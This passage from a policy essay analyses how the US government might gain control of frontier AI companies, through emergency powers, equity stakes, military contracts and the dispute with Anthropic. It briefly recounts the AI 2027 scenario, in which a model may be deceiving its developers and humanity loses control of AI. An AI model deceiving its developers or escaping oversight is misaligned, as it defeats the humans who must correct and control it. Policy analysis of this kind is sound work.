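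Frontier AI resembles both industries. Like a mine, a data centre is expensive to build and cannot be moved. But a model loses most of its commercial value within months, when a newer one appears, as Schneier on Security pointed out. A government that seized this year's weights would soon need the same staff to train the next model. So the companies will probably keep much of their bargaining power as long as progress is fast and depends on their staff.

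Vernon's theory was also about foreign companies. American AI companies have more support from lawyers, lobbyists and voters than a foreign mining company usually has, but they have fewer other countries to go to.

### Powers that outlast a crisis

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a *ratchet* in the growth of the American government through two world wars and the Depression. In an emergency the public wants action and the government takes new powers. When the emergency ends, the government gives up only some of them and ends up with more authority than it would have had without the crisis. The other powers survive because the new agencies have staff and clients who defend them, courts have approved the measures, and the public has got used to them. After the First World War, for example, Washington returned the railways to their owners but regulated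 them more heavily than before.

The Defense Production Act has outlasted the crisis it was written for. Congress passed it during the Korean War, and 76 years later the Department of War threatened to use it against an AI company.

The law's recent history also shows that the government's power can shrink again. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the act to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An executive order of June 2026 then restored some of the government's access by inviting companies to show officials their advanced models up to 30 days before release, a scheme the Cairo Review describes as voluntary.

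The same summer, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because it believed users could get around the model's safeguards. Nobody had settled who had the authority to decide this, and the cloud provider, the company, the intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised. The Cairo Review expects the confusion to lead to demands for a formal review process. That would be an example of Higgs's ratchet, but the restriction was temporary, and one episode cannot show how much government control would remain after the next one.

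Higgs's claim is hard to test in general because nobody can observe how large the government would have become without the crisis. His account is more useful as a warning about what temporary orders leave behind. An order matters more if it leaves an office, a reporting duty or a precedent than if it expires completely.

### A new purpose

A government may join a project to help its economy and later want it mainly as a weapon. This can happen gradually as officials find more uses for the models. An agency that uses a model to summarise documents can change supplier with little trouble. But an agency that has built its cyber operations around the model will want a guarantee that the company cannot withdraw it during a conflict.

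Some of this dependence already exists. The Cairo Review cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards much tighter control: military dependence, a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough.

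The companies themselves contribute to tighter government control. Anthropic described Mythos as too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations. The Cairo Review argues that a company that does this has already accepted the main argument for state control, which is that some models are too consequential to treat as ordinary products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objects to comparisons between AI chips and atomic bombs partly for this reason. He also sells chips for video games and medical imaging, and governments that think of chips as bombs will want to control them like bombs. But if a model really can find dangerous software flaws on a large scale, the NSA will want it however the companies describe it.

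### When a takeover pays: an illustration

A simple calculation shows how these causes can combine. The numbers are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars or any other measure of what officials care about. A government is deciding whether to take over a company for good or continue as its partner. A takeover pays when

W + (q − p)/(1 − d) > c + dR/(1 − d)

- W is the one-off gain from being the only one to possess the technology.
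- p is the government's yearly benefit from the partnership, and q is its yearly benefit after a takeover.
- c is the immediate cost, such as compensation, lawsuits and disruption.
- R is the yearly loss of trust elsewhere, as other companies and allies become warier of working with the government.
- d is the weight officials give to next year compared with this year, between 0 and 1.

The fraction 1/(1 − d) adds up all the years to come. It equals 10 when d is 0.9 and only 2 when d is 0.5. R is multiplied by an extra d because the loss of trust begins a year after the takeover.

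Suppose that c = 20, R = 3, and officials run the company slightly worse than its owners did, so q − p = −1.

| | d = 0.9 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cost | 20 | 20 |
| Benefits lost through worse management | 10 | 2 |
| Trust lost elsewhere | 27 | 3 |
| W must exceed | 57 | 25 |

A prize worth 40 would tempt the impatient government but not the patient one. Most of the difference comes from the loss of trust, which totals 27 for the patient government and 3 for the impatient one.

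Officials can become impatient in this sense without becoming careless. Suppose they normally give next year a weight of 0.9, but come to believe that each year there is a four-in-nine chance that AI will permanently settle the contest between states, after which nobody's trust will matter. Next year counts only if the contest is still open, so its weight falls to 0.9 × 5/9, or 0.5. A reputation for keeping promises then matters less to them, because they expect fewer chances to use it. The same belief makes the technology look more valuable, which raises W as the threshold falls.

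The most important assumption behind this result may be that the government gets the prize, W, at once. If it needs two years to turn the seized models into an advantage, it must discount W too. The patient government then needs a prize of about 70 and the impatient one needs 100, so impatience makes a takeover less attractive. Officials who believe AI will be decisive are therefore less restrained by reputation only if they also believe they can use what they seize in time.

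The example also assumes that the company still works after the takeover. If half the researchers leave and the yearly loss is 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 57 to 147 for the patient government and from 25 to 43 for the impatient one.

W also depends on exclusivity. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) puts the best Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, three to six months behind the leading American ones. A government that seizes a model gains little from sole possession if others can soon get one nearly as good. (A few months might still be enough to win a very fast race.)

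Finally, the formula covers only partnership and complete takeover, but a government can also take a smaller step. Suppose W is 30 and d is 0.9, so a takeover is not worthwhile. A rule that gives officials a veto over releases might provide a third of the prize, or 10, at a tenth of each cost. The threshold for the rule is 5.7, so it is easily worthwhile. Next year officials can make the same calculation about another rule. This explains drift better than seizure, since a government that would never choose a takeover in a single decision may still end up with most of the decision rights.

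### What holds a government back

In the example, the immediate loss makes up about a third of the patient government's threshold but four-fifths of the impatient government's. Officials who believe little time is left will worry less about a slow loss of trust than about something going wrong next week. So it matters how quickly each restraint takes effect.

Employees can quickly put pressure on whoever controls their company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within a week. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but gives up the idea after employees protest. But a government has more ways than a board to stop people leaving. Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast a state AI project with strict vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to quit.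 Employees also lose bargaining power as AI takes over their work. By the spring of 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain can dismiss staff who fail security checks with only a modest setback, because AI already does most of the research.

Governments also lack people who know how to build frontier models. The Cairo Review's account of China is the best evidence that this shortage matters. The Chinese state can force a company to cooperate much more easily than the US government can, yet it leaves its leading laboratories in private hands and steers them through computing power, purchasing and regulation. The Cairo Review says this is partly because the state fears losing researchers and slowing the work. Chinese policy documents stress pay reform, recruitment and the freedom to move between employers, which supports that reading but does not prove it.

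A lack of expertise may only delay a government. Aschenbrenner recalls that American officials first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi just $6,000 for his work on nuclear reactions. For months in 1941, they ignored a British conclusion that a bomb was inevitable. But later that year they launched a full programme and recruited the scientists they needed.

The companies' high market value restrains the government for as long as it lasts, because a takeover would be expensive and could frighten investors across the industry. Lesser measures may frighten them much less. When the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a financial instrument that tracks the company's expected value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Astral Codex Ten thinks investors stayed calm partly because Anthropic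 seemed likely to win on appeal, so the price may mostly have reflected confidence in the courts.

Courts can slow a takeover, which is a serious problem for a government in a hurry. The Cairo Review expects disputes over compensation, intellectual property and the constitution that would be hard to resolve quickly. *AI 2027*, by contrast, assumes that judges and members of Congress would be too slow, too deferential to the president or too poorly informed to stop the executive branch. It also suggests that the government might win over company leaders who could otherwise sue.

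Voters are the least reliable restraint, because they may want more control. In June 2026 the R Street Institute made the free-market case against government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. According to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026), President Trump had spoken warmly a few days earlier of making the public a partner in AI companies, an idea close to one from the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. In October the journalist Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology. These views come from politicians and commentators and do not measure public opinion, but they suggest that a president could present tighter control as popular.

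### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to ignore the problem for too long and then act suddenly, as they had at the start of the Covid pandemic. Frightening demonstrations of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs, would convince them to take charge. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

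Aschenbrenner argued that this had to happen because private companies could not protect their models from Chinese intelligence, and because nobody would let a chief executive command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Competing start-ups, he thought, would also find it hard to slow down together if a model seemed dangerous. He was less sure that a government would handle these problems well, and called the project inevitable but not necessarily good.

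His forecast allows for more kinds of arrangement than the usual comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. Without owning the companies, the government could work with them as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or set up a joint venture with laboratories and cloud providers. This makes the forecast more plausible but harder to judge, because a large defence contract might or might not be the beginning of the project.

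### The government's part in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a more gradual process. The Department of Defense quietly signs a contract with OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis and research. In February 2027 an aide drafts a memo with options up to full nationalisation. Advisers from the technology industry warn the president that drastic action could ruin a productive company, so the president only adds security requirements to the contract. China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model before the changes take effect, and the White House then places military and intelligence staff in the company's security team.

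In May the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models. In August officials prepare a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be deceiving its developers. The government expands the contract again and creates an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

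In one of the two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model, and humanity eventually loses control of AI. In the other, the president uses the act to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, according to a passage quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*.

AI 2027 contains all four causes of drift. Officials amend one contract as new capabilities appear, OpenBrain depends on their goodwill, each crisis gives the government another power, and a commercial project becomes part of an arms race. The scenario is fiction, so it cannot confirm the theory, but it describes how a government could take control of a company without buying it.

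### What had happened by late 2026

| Forecast | Expected | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: a government AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | None, but the deadline had not passed |
| Aschenbrenner: leading laboratories merge | By 2028 | No merger; they still competed |
| Aschenbrenner: Congress pays trillions for chips and power | By 2028 | Companies paid for most of it |
| *AI 2027*: a direct defence contract with the leading company | Late 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI already did such work |
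| *AI 2027*: a plan to use the Defense Production Act | August 2027 | A threat in February 2026, over terms of use |
| *AI 2027*: a joint oversight committee | October 2027 | None; early access for officials was voluntary |

In mid-2026 the two-year scorecard marked Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project as "Open". It marked his prediction that open models would fall far behind as wrong, and argued that this weakens the case for a state project. A reader replied that the best private models were still far enough ahead to drive an arms race. Both could be right, because open models may make a monopoly less valuable without making officials feel safe.

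*AI 2027* predicted the kind of conflict better than its cause. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits the scenario with anticipating something like the fight over Fable. But officials turned to the Defense Production Act a year and a half earlier than in the story, and they did so because a company had limited what the armed forces could do with its model, not because weights had been stolen. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

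A draft bill by US Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Cairo Review describes this as early contingency planning rather than immediate policy.

### Current forecasts of nationalisation

Published probabilities of government control range from 14% to 75%, mostly because the questions differ. On Kalshi, traders bet real money on whether the US government will take "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030. PredictMarketCap listed the chance at 37% on 18 March 2026, and Octagon AI later listed it at 40%, with only 419 contracts traded. A few bets can move a market this small. The question also covers far more than the takeover of a leading laboratory, since control of one project at a minor company could be enough.

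In late 2025, 82 forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 20% chance that the US government would "take control of any US AI company or project before 2029" (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025). Forecasters on an older Metaculus question, *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024), gave a 75% chance of "soft nationalization" of any frontier company, but only three people had answered.

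The lowest figure, 14%, concerns a single company and a nearer date. It comes from Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*, a tiny play-money market, as of April 2026. Its definition is the most useful of the group because it includes a government power to override the board on core business decisions or on the development and deployment of models, even if the company keeps all its shareholders.

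The most detailed forecast is in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Forecasters gave an average chance of 28%, and subject experts 40%, that a US government-led project would build and acquire a highly advanced AI, which the paper labels AIR-10. They were very uncertain, with an average 90% confidence interval from 11% to 61%. A government-led consortium was the most likely form at 14%, followed by a single private contractor at 9%. A government laboratory and a nationalised company each got 4%, and legal compulsion of a private company got 3%. Participants thought a successful project would be almost as likely to be under military or intelligence control (46%) as under a civilian department (54%).

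## Control through shares and public money

Several of these forecasts depend on whether officials can overrule a company's board. Buying shares does not necessarily give a government that power, though people often assume it does. The size of the stake is a poor guide to control, because a government can have a veto over a company while owning 1% of it and almost no say in another while owning 10%.

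An ordinary share gives its holder a claim to dividends and a vote, mainly on board members and large changes such as mergers. The terms of a stake can leave out the vote, as at the hypothetical Alder AI, or add the right to name a director. A director sees the company's plans early and votes on its budget and its chief executive. A veto is narrower, because its holder can block certain decisions but cannot force the company to act.

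The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel pays no dividend and is mostly a veto. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025, President Trump gained the power to block certain plant closures and to stop the company from moving production abroad or its headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

A government can have informal influence over a company without owning shares in it, as the US government did with Intel. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Two weeks later Tan was still chief executive, and Intel had agreed to give the government almost a tenth of the company. The order of events does not prove that the demand led to the deal.

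### Intel's 9.9% and Weibo's 1%

The Department of Commerce agreed to pay Intel $8.9 billion for up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. The money came from grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid, according to Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025).

The US government's 10% stake in Intel brings no board seat, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel* (2025). Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government must also vote for the board's nominees and proposals, except when a vote would harm Intel's relationship with the government or breach the agreement. This mainly strengthens Intel's directors, because shareholders who want to remove them now need more than 55% of the shares that the government does not hold, if everyone votes.

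The government cannot forbid Intel to sell its chipmaking business, but it can make a sale costly through a *warrant*, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrant covers another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, and the government can use it only if Intel's stake in the business falls below 51% within five years. If the shares were then trading at $30, the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $7.2 billion, mostly at the other shareholders' expense.

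The Department of Commerce can also amend the agreement on its own to comply with later changes in federal law, which could let the partnership drift toward government control. Intel warned investors that the government's power over laws and regulations, combined with its stake, might limit future deals. It added that foreign subsidy rules could become a problem for Intel, which makes 76% of its sales abroad.

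China's *special management shares* work almost the other way round. In 2020 a state fund linked to the country's internet regulator bought 1% of the main Chinese operating company of Weibo, a social network. The terms, which Weibo disclosed to its American investors, were much stronger than Intel's:

| | US government in Intel | Chinese state fund in Weibo's operating company |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | 9.9% | 1% |
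| Price | $8.9 billion, from grants already awarded | About 10.7 million yuan (roughly $1.5 million) |
| Board | No seat | One of three directors |
| Veto | None, but a warrant penalises one kind of sale | Certain decisions about content and future fundraising |

In 2021 another state investor took a 1% stake and one of three board seats in a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of China's leading AI developers. ByteDance said the arrangement concerned licences for its Chinese services and did not affect TikTok abroad.

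It is hard to tell how much power these shares add. Chinese regulators can order a company to remove content or withdraw a product without sitting on its board. A board seat mainly lets the state object to a plan before the company carries it out. In an AI company, a state director could hear about a large training run before it started, even if no law required the company to report it.

### The proposals of 2026

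By June 2026 the Trump administration held stakes in about 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). None of the companies Lichtenberg named was a frontier AI developer, but OpenAI had already offered the government a stake. In April it proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to households. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been discussing a government stake with White House officials for more than a year, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). Under the plan for a government stake, OpenAI would donate the shares.

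Trump confirmed on 5 June that he was considering stakes in AI companies and would soon meet their leaders. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had warned that morning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested a 5% stake and wanted all the leading companies to give one (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). At a valuation of $850 billion (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), OpenAI's contribution would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American.

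A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, of 50% of the stock of every company with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work within 90 days. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. According to a summary of the bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could have more than four. Half of the votes would be just enough for the commission to block any proposal that needs a majority. Sanders told reporters he wanted the public to be able "to stand up and say no", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

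The promised income looks much less certain than the votes. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. That comes to $350 billion a year. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would come from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. That is nearly as much as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

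Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that the companies named in the bill did not answer the outlet's questions about it. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the bill "asset seizure", according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*. Anthropic had earlier suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote instead about sharing the gains through taxes, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described the company as "sitting it out".

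In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a fund. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The initial 5% matches Altman's figure, but Anthropic owns the fund and decides who benefits and what they receive. The public gets no ownership or decision rights.

| Proposal | Who would use the votes | Position in early December 2026 |
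|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Not settled | A policy paper |
| A 5% stake in each leading company | Not settled | Reported talks, with no public agreement |
| Sanders's 50% tax | A public commission | In the Senate Finance Committee since 18 June, at the last recorded action |
| Anthropic's own fund | Nobody, since its shares carry no general votes | Set up, with about 5% of the company |

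Trump ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Beecher Local found that none existed in June 2026. Sanders's bill had one sponsor, according to BillTrack50, and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### What 5% of Anthropic would buy

Anthropic's planned stock market listing would give public investors very little say. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, describes five classes of share. Public investors can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same claim to income but generally no vote. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry a vote on only a few matters.

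The remaining two classes consist of one share each, and neither entitles its holder to income. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, holds the Class T share and uses it to elect most of the board. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders will hold the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on almost all other shareholder decisions.

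Suppose a public fund buys 5% of Anthropic on the stock market, and a fifth of the company is Class N shares. The fund then has 5/80 of the Class A shares, or 6.25%. Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general votes, so the fund has about 3.1% of the general votes. It has no vote on the directors whom the trust elects, and the founders can outvote it on the others. Even if the government bought every Class A share, the founders would still have more votes.

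The fund would still be entitled to 5% of whatever Anthropic paid its shareholders. But Mowshowitz expects no dividends (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), so the public might receive no money until the fund sold shares at a profit.

The fund's votes could matter more later. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share of the votes is split in the same proportions as the public Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The fund would then have 6.25% of the general votes, but the trust would still choose most directors.

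This structure would also complicate Sanders's tax. If the government took half of the Class A and Class N shares but left the founders' share alone, it would get only about 25% of the general votes, too few to block anything by itself. His bill would need separate provisions for two powerful shares because they can't be divided in half.

The 5% stake would give the government far more power if it came with a few extra terms. A golden share would let officials veto a model release or a transfer of weights, however everyone else voted. A single director would let the government learn the board's plans, though not control the board. The largest gain might come from the right to appoint members of Anthropic's five-seat trust. If trustees decide by majority, a government that could appoint three of them could choose most of the company's directors without owning any ordinary shares. The founders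 and employees together could still overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz.

A government cannot buy any of these rights on the stock market, and a company is most likely to grant them when it needs something from the government.

### When a company runs short of money

In December 2008 General Motors was close to running out of cash, and President Bush's administration lent it $13.4 billion. In March 2009 President Obama's officials rejected the carmaker's recovery plan and asked its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign. He did, although the government was then mainly a lender. GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June, and a new company bought its better assets with public money. The US Treasury received 60.8% of the new company's shares. The rest went to the governments of Canada and Ontario, a health-care trust for retired workers, and the old company's creditors.

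The Obama administration helped choose GM's new board but promised to stay out of daily management and to vote only on a few major matters. The Treasury sold its stake fairly quickly. It cut the stake to about a third when GM returned to the stock market in November 2010, sold 200 million shares back to the company in December 2012, and sold its last shares a year later. It recovered about $39 billion of the $49.5 billion it had put in. The rescue's limits on executive pay ended once the Treasury no longer owned shares.

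The government gave up its control in this case, contrary to what Higgs's ratchet might suggest. But officials wanted to save jobs and had no particular use for a car company. They might be slower to sell an AI company whose models their intelligence agencies depended on.

Frontier AI companies have committed to spend far more than GM's rescue cost. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at about $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. The company expects to pay much of the difference out of future sales, and it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Some competitors are in a weaker position. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and Elon Musk's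 xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to Lichtenberg.

Such companies depend on investors' confidence, which weakened that autumn. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December 2026 that an index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported in November that investors were worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending.

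A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money. A company worth $1 trillion can raise $50 billion by selling new shares equal to about 5% of the business. If its value falls to $200 billion, it has to sell about 20% to raise the same amount. If private investors then refuse to buy at any acceptable price, a government that provides the money can ask for shares and also for the right to appoint directors, vetoes or a say over releases. But the company may not need a rescue, because a fall in its share price doesn't reduce the cash it already has, and it could also cut spending, sell data centres or merge with a richer competitor.

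Lichtenberg calls a public stake in companies with such large losses "a bailout in a blazer". The phrase fits a government that buys new shares, but not Altman's plan, in which OpenAI would donate shares and receive no cash. The donation could still make a later rescue more likely, because the government's shares would lose value if the company failed. Ethan Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects the companies may want a form of insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

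Sanders's bill would forbid using his fund for bailouts. Tech Policy Press suggests planning in advance how essential public services would continue if a developer failed, and placing important model infrastructure with a third party. Officials could then keep a hospital or an agency running without saving the company, so they would have less reason to take it over.

### Sharing the gains and regulating the company

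The best argument for public shares is that AI might move income from workers to the owners of capital. Most people own few shares or none, so a public fund would give them an asset that rises in value as their wages come under pressure. But a small stake would give each person little. If a 50% stake in the companies covered by Sanders's bill is worth $7 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $700 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $100, and Altman's plan seems to cover fewer companies.

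However, Axios saw a conflict of interest in OpenAI's offer, since the government would be regulating its own investment. If delaying a dangerous model cut the company's value by $100 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion on paper, and one with Sanders's 50% would lose $50 billion. His commissioners would have to promote both public safety and financial solvency, which would conflict in this case.

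The objection needs some qualification, because the government already takes 21% of every company's taxable profits through the federal corporate income tax, which is a larger claim on income than a 5% stake. However, the tax applies to whichever company earns the profit, so the Treasury has little reason to favour one company over another. A stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favour it over Google. Altman's idea of taking 5% from every leading company would reduce that bias, but officials would still have a reason to protect those companies from newcomers and free open-weight models.

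Tech Policy Press proposes to address the conflict by making the stake passive. A separate fund would hold the shares, with limited or no voting rights, and ministries that regulate or buy AI would not manage them. The companies would get no exemption from competition or liability law. These rules would reduce the conflict, but they would also remove the power to stop harmful decisions, which is Sanders's main reason for wanting shares. A government could accept that loss if it only wants to spread the gains, though it could also do so through taxes, as Amodei suggests. If it wants to restrain the companies, it could use general laws without becoming an owner.

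So far, the US government has not separated its roles as shareholder and regulator. The Department of Commerce, which received the Intel shares, also runs the export controls that determine which foreign customers may buy advanced American chips.

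## Control through military contracts and emergency powers

The US government can also gain influence over an AI company by buying from it. A military customer can insist on its own terms of use and decide which suppliers may do classified work. It can also use government powers to order a company to serve it first, or to tell other companies to stop dealing with a supplier. In 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, used or threatened to use all of these powers against Anthropic, which had refused to allow two military uses of its Claude models.

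### How a customer gains control

An AI company usually attaches a *usage policy* to its models, a list of things the customer promises not to do with them. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the department began using a special version, Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see what officials typed into Claude Gov, and could not change or switch off a model already running on the department's systems. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce its usage policy.

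Classified work ties a company to its customer more closely. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the department cleared it for top-secret projects. Like Vernon's mine, a clearance is worth little to anyone except the government that granted it, which can revoke it.

Losing the contract itself, which Anthropic won in July 2025, would have cost the company little, since it was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Exclusion from all federal business was a much bigger threat, because many companies that sell to the government also use Claude. Anthropic estimated that a full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the contract's yearly value. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug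 Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and a judge suspended the ban before anyone could check it. Still, a customer that can frighten away other customers can have much more power over a company than its share of sales suggests.

### The Defense Production Act, part by part

The Defense Production Act gives the president several powers, but it does not let the president simply take over a company, because Congress allowed the original power to requisition property to lapse in the 1950s.

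| Part of the act | What the president can do | What an AI company might have to provide | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Make a company accept a defence order and fill it before others | Computing time, or a model it already sells | Whether the company can insist on its usual limits on use |
| Allocation | Direct scarce materials, services and facilities to chosen users | Chips, electricity or data-centre space | Moving a working data centre from one AI developer to another |
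| Loans and purchases | Lend money, guarantee loans and promise to buy | Nothing by force, but the money can carry conditions | Paying for a frontier training run |
| Information gathering | Demand reports and inspect records | Test results and the size of training runs | Whether courts would accept permanent reporting by AI developers |
| Voluntary agreements | Let competitors cooperate, with a defence against antitrust claims | Nothing by force | An agreement on when to train or release a model |

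Computing time is the easiest thing for the US Defense Department to compel under the Defense Production Act. The department already places some 300,000 priority orders a year, mostly routine ones for military equipment, and cloud companies sell computing as a standard service. If a cloud company had promised 10,000 chips to a bank for June, the department could use a priority order to get them instead, and the act would protect the company if the bank sued over the delay.

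The act is harder to apply to an AI model. Under its regulations, a supplier can't impose different conditions on a priority order than on a comparable ordinary order, but it can reject an order if the buyer refuses its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The department could reply that Claude Gov already had looser terms than the commercial version, so the limits were open to negotiation. No court has ruled on this, and the executive branch wrote the regulations and could change them.

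Forcing a company to supply a changed model is harder still. jhallard, who has worked on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, imagines an escalating dispute. Officials first obtain an existing model without the contractual limits. Within a few months competitors have better models, so the officials demand the company's newest one. That model refuses some military tasks because of how the company trained it, so they demand a retrained version. The company answers that nobody can order it to supply a product that doesn't exist, and that officials can't specify the product in technical terms anyway. jhallard thinks a determined government would eventually win, but offers the scenario as a thought experiment, not legal analysis.

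The nearest precedent is from March 2020, when President Trump used the Defense Production Act to order ventilators from General Motors, which had never made them. But GM was already preparing to build another company's design, so the order did not test whether the government could make an unwilling company invent something.

Staff have the clearest protection, because the act excludes employment contracts from the priority power. The president can't use that power to keep a researcher from resigning. The criminal fine of up to $10,000 is small for a company of this size, though executives who wilfully disobey could spend a year in prison.

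The other parts of the act work less directly. During the Covid pandemic, officials used the allocation power to keep masks and gloves in the country, a much more limited use than the transfer of data centres imagined in *AI 2027*. The power to lend and purchase can lead to part-ownership. In 2025 the Pentagon used it to invest $400 million in the mining company MP Materials, and became its largest shareholder. President Biden relied on the information power for his 2023 order on AI developers. The Cairo Review notes that the Commerce Department then began turning the order into regular reporting rules, but the department never finished them.

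Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them, though the authority for voluntary agreements is permanent. The last multi-year renewal, in 2018, ran until 30 September 2025, and a short extension carried the temporary powers to 30 September 2026. The power that the department threatened to use against Anthropic in February would therefore expire within eight months unless Congress extended it again.

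### From a contract to an ultimatum

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic's policy for the department already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and the company agreed to remove most of the remaining restrictions. It kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

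Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for each. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without people in charge, and that a mistake could be disastrous. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing laws were not written to cover. For example, an agency could buy the location records of millions of phones and use a model to profile every owner, which a few analysts could not do. This would be mass surveillance even if each purchase were legal.

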